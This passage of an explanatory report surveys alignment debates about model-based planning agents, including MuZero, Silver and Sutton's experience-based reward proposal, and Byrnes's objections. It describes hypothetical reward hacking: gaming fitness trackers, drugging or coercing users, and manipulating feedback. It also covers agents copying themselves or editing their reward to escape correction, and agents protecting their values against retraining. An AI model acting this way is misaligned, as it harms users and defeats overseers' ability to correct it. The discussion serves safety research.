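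The earlier glitch example roughly shows how much reflection could help. Suppose an agent knows that one plan in 1,000 has a harmful glitch, and can choose how many plans to compare. It does best by comparing about 45, which gives an average true value of about 1.3. If it thinks glitches are ten times rarer than they are, it will compare about 350 plans, and the average true value will fall to about 0, no better than a random plan. So a reflective agent can protect itself without changing its evaluator, but it has to know how often the evaluator fails, and pessimism requires similar knowledge.

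### An exploit or a clever new idea?

Steven Byrnes replied that Turner's objection is mainly to simple graders that nobody updates and that have to judge a huge range of unusual plans. He also doubted that giving the agent direct values removes the conflict between planner and grader, since it could reappear between the agent and the programmer. Suppose the programmer wants diamonds, and training produces an agent that values diamonds as the agent understands them. If the two concepts differ, the agent's favorite plan may be one that fits only its own concept. The programmer will call this plan an exploit, but for the agent it is a new way to make what it values.

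After the two talked, Turner attributed much of the disagreement to unclear writing. He clarified that "grader optimization" means the grader's output is the main or only thing the agent optimizes.

Byrnes's point implies that reflection can help an agent catch errors that conflict with something else it knows, but not errors in the concept it is aiming at. Suppose the robot arm's agent tracks the cup's position separately from its reward model. When the gripper stops in front of the cup, the reward model outputs 0.95, but the agent also represents the cup as standing on the table. If it aims to lift the cup, it has the information to reject this plan. But suppose the agent learned what a grasp is from raters who mistook a gripper in front of a cup for a grasp. Its concept of a grasp may then include that position, and thinking harder about its goal won't reveal the mistake.

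### Which claims apply to MuZero?

MuZero can't reflect in the sense used in the debate. Its programmers set the number of simulations and the rule for choosing branches, so it can't decide that a search is likely to mislead it. Because its latent states don't have to describe the scene, a MuZero agent controlling the arm might also have no separate record of the cup's position that it could use to detect a wrong reward.

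MuZero isn't designed to find errors in its value function either, but the argument from selection still applies to it. Atari games have at most 18 actions, but five moves in a row can already form about 1.9 million sequences, so Turner's exception for small action sets doesn't cover MuZero's plans. Its main protection is still that its small searches reach very few of these sequences.

| Claim | MuZero as built | Hypothetical reflective agent |
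|---|---|---|
| Ranking by predicted value can select an overrated plan | Yes | Yes, if it compares enough plans |
| The agent can decline to run a risky search | No | Yes, if it can predict how the search would mislead it |
| Other knowledge can expose an overrated outcome | Not by design | Yes, unless the error is in its concept of the goal |
| The agent can act to protect its present values | No, its model covers only the game | Possibly, if it models its own training |

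The evidence that an agent like value-child is possible comes mostly from people, who plan without falling for every flaw in their own judgment. Another participant pointed to ChatGPT, which misbehaves on many inputs but doesn't steer conversations toward them. These observations suggest that capable behavior is possible without exhaustive search, but they don't show how to train an agent that will keep behaving this way as it becomes more capable.

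### Rewards that users adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, predict that a new generation of agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from experience instead of human data. David Silver led the work on AlphaZero and MuZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. They propose computing rewards with a neural network that combines measurable signals, such as profit or energy use, to suit the user's goal. For "improve my fitness" it might use heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken, and for "help me learn Spanish" it might use exam results. Users' reports of how satisfied they are would adjust the network, so a small amount of human data could guide a lot of independent learning.

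In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) agrees that powerful AI will probably come from such agents, but argues that this plan would make them dangerous. A capable agent could raise the user's step count by attaching their fitness tracker to a paint shaker, or raise their sleep score by drugging them. It could also force the user to exercise, or bribe whoever runs the Spanish exam.

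He reads the plan as two nested optimizations. With 100 signals $x_i$ and weights $w_i$, it can be written as

$$r_w=\sum_{i=1}^{100}w_i x_i,\qquad \pi_w=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi;r_w),\qquad w^*=\arg\max_w F(\pi_w)$$

The agent finds the policy $\pi_w$ that maximizes its expected return $J$ under the reward $r_w$, while an outer process picks the weights that produce the best user feedback $F$. Byrnes's central objection is that no method for choosing the weights helps if every choice leads a capable agent to dangerous behavior. He supports this strong premise with examples but doesn't prove it. The premise must also be limited to useful rewards, since setting all weights to zero gives the agent nothing to pursue.

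In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver answers that human feedback would correct such behavior early. If a system told to make paperclips began to distress people, it would detect the distress and switch to a different combination of signals. Silver adds, "I don't want to claim that we have the answers", and says that making this safe needs an enormous amount of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that the proposers also argue that agents acting in the real world could learn to recognize unintended consequences, and that slow processes such as medical studies would limit how fast agents can advance.

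User feedback should work well for the paint shaker. The user sees an absurd step count and complains, and the network gives steps less weight. This is another form of the correction loop and works only under the same conditions. Byrnes adds that an agent rewarded for good feedback may find it easier to force or manipulate people into giving it. In his answer, Silver doesn't explain how the network would distinguish real satisfaction from satisfaction the agent has produced by pressure or deception.

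The two sides agree more about weaker agents. Byrnes expects the usual cycle of training an agent, watching it and fixing the reward to keep producing impressive and profitable systems for quite a while. His example is the boat-racing game Coast Runners, where an agent collected points by spinning in circles while on fire instead of finishing the race. Programmers can turn off such an agent and change how it earns points. He thinks this stops working once an agent plans well enough to treat their intervention as an obstacle. The Coast Runners agent learned by trial and error without a world model, so it is evidence about badly chosen rewards but not about planners.

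Limiting the agent to short-term rewards might remove some of the danger. According to Byrnes, DeepMind researchers studied this in a method called MONA, and want to avoid long-term strategies that people can't understand. Silver and Sutton present such strategies as an advantage. Byrnes finds MONA too limiting and agrees with Silver and Sutton that very capable AI probably needs long-term goals.

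Yann LeCun's 2022 position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a planner even closer to the agents in this report. It searches for actions whose predicted outcomes have a low cost. Designers fix part of the cost, and a trained critic predicts future costs. Byrnes makes the same complaint about this proposal, that it treats an unsolved alignment problem as if its solution were already known in outline. Any agent of this type evaluates plans partly with a learned critic, whose predictions may not match the fixed cost or reward in situations unlike its training. The real cost corrects the critic after the agent has acted, but that is too late if the agent's plan was to copy itself elsewhere or edit its own reward.

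### Does EfficientZero show the predicted failure?

Many people avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would feel good. This is Byrnes's clearest example of a learned value function diverging from its reward. An agent might similarly avoid a reward because it predicts the reward would change its values.

Participants in another forum debate discussed an agent that avoids a blueberry for this reason. One replied that EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that learns Atari games from much less play, doesn't behave like this. If its model predicts that the blueberry is rewarding, the search finds that reward and the agent eats the blueberry. He added that a value function can depart from the true reward in theory without doing so often in practice.

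This is right about such agents as they have been built. Suppose eating the blueberry has a predicted reward of 5 and a later value of 0, while walking past it has a total of 3. The search favors the blueberry because the score doesn't account for how training will later change the network. But since this agent doesn't model its own training, the example gives little evidence about one that does. It also doesn't address the worry about overrated plans, since the blueberry's reward is real. The point about frequency is stronger, and it fits the wide range of adversarial rates that Tian and colleagues measured.

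### Would such agents lack what language models inherit?

Byrnes's case that a shift to these agents would raise the risk also depends on a comparison with chatbots. Pretraining turns observations directly into behavior, so a language model that learns to expect the letter "a" in some context also writes "a" there. An agent that learns from rewards doesn't automatically do what it observes. If it sees a man queue for ice cream, it learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but it will join the queue only if it already wants some. Watching people be kind would likewise teach it what kindness achieves without making it kind. Most people have innate social drives that make kindness rewarding in itself, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would do the same for an agent.

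An agent with a learned world model or search can inherit some human behavior if its designers want it to. Dreamer 4 and the game agents of Jacob and colleagues do so through penalties that keep them close to human play. Silver and Sutton's agents would probably inherit less, because they are meant to move beyond human data, and a strong pull toward human behavior would interfere with that.

In February 2026, Byrnes restated his position in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). He says an AI can achieve impressive things either by imitating people, which he considers the source of nearly all of today's language models' abilities, or by searching for actions that bring about outcomes it wants, which he calls consequentialism. He argues that language models that rely on imitation will never get far beyond human knowledge, so developers will either give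 them the full power of consequentialism or build superintelligence by other means, and the risk arises in both cases. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* presents a milder version of this trade-off, in which a language model trained only to predict is probably less dangerous than a model-based agent but also less capable.

Commenters questioned whether these are the only options. One pointed out that reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of language-model training, and that a model could become better at pursuing goals while keeping the humanlike goals it learned in pretraining. The commenter also asked why a model couldn't learn to imitate the way people invent things, which would take it beyond its training data without making it ruthless.

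Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of language models spend the equivalent of thousands of years in a sealed virtual world and have to develop new science there, as humanity did. Errors will pile up unless something selects which new ideas to keep. He argues that this selection has to depend on whether ideas achieve goals, and that over time it will dilute whatever the models inherited from human text. The commenter replied that human inventors also select ideas by their results, yet most aren't ruthless. That seems a good objection to the claim that selection by results must produce ruthlessness, but it relies on the models keeping something like human social instincts through a very long period of further learning, and nobody has tested that.

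### Who is building these agents in 2026?

According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which plans to pursue this vision. The post cites reports of a first funding round of around one billion dollars, the largest ever for a European startup. The funding isn't evidence that the agents will work or that their reward scheme will be safe. LeCun's approach has already produced working planners. V-JEPA 2 uses the type of predictive network his paper proposed, but it plans toward goal images and has no reward model trained on human judgments, so it doesn't test the reward problem Byrnes describes.

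In an early 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, Byrnes revised his claim that language models would plateau. He now considers "plateau" the wrong word because they keep improving, and says that if forced to guess earlier, he would have expected them to be less powerful than they are. He still thinks they will never match the human brain in some respects, mainly on problems far from anything in their training data, and still expects a different type of AI to overtake them. Asked for the probability of doom, he reluctantly said 90 percent, with many caveats.

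Shapira had also changed his mind a little after using the coding agent Claude Code. He had thought it would be hard to build an agent that does a task without trying to optimize everything around it, but Claude Code works for a while, stops and waits for the next instruction. Byrnes replied that the more powerful systems he worries about would have quite a different disposition because they would be trained differently. If Byrnes is right, the good behavior of coding agents that started from human text is weak evidence about how an agent trained mostly on rewards would behave.
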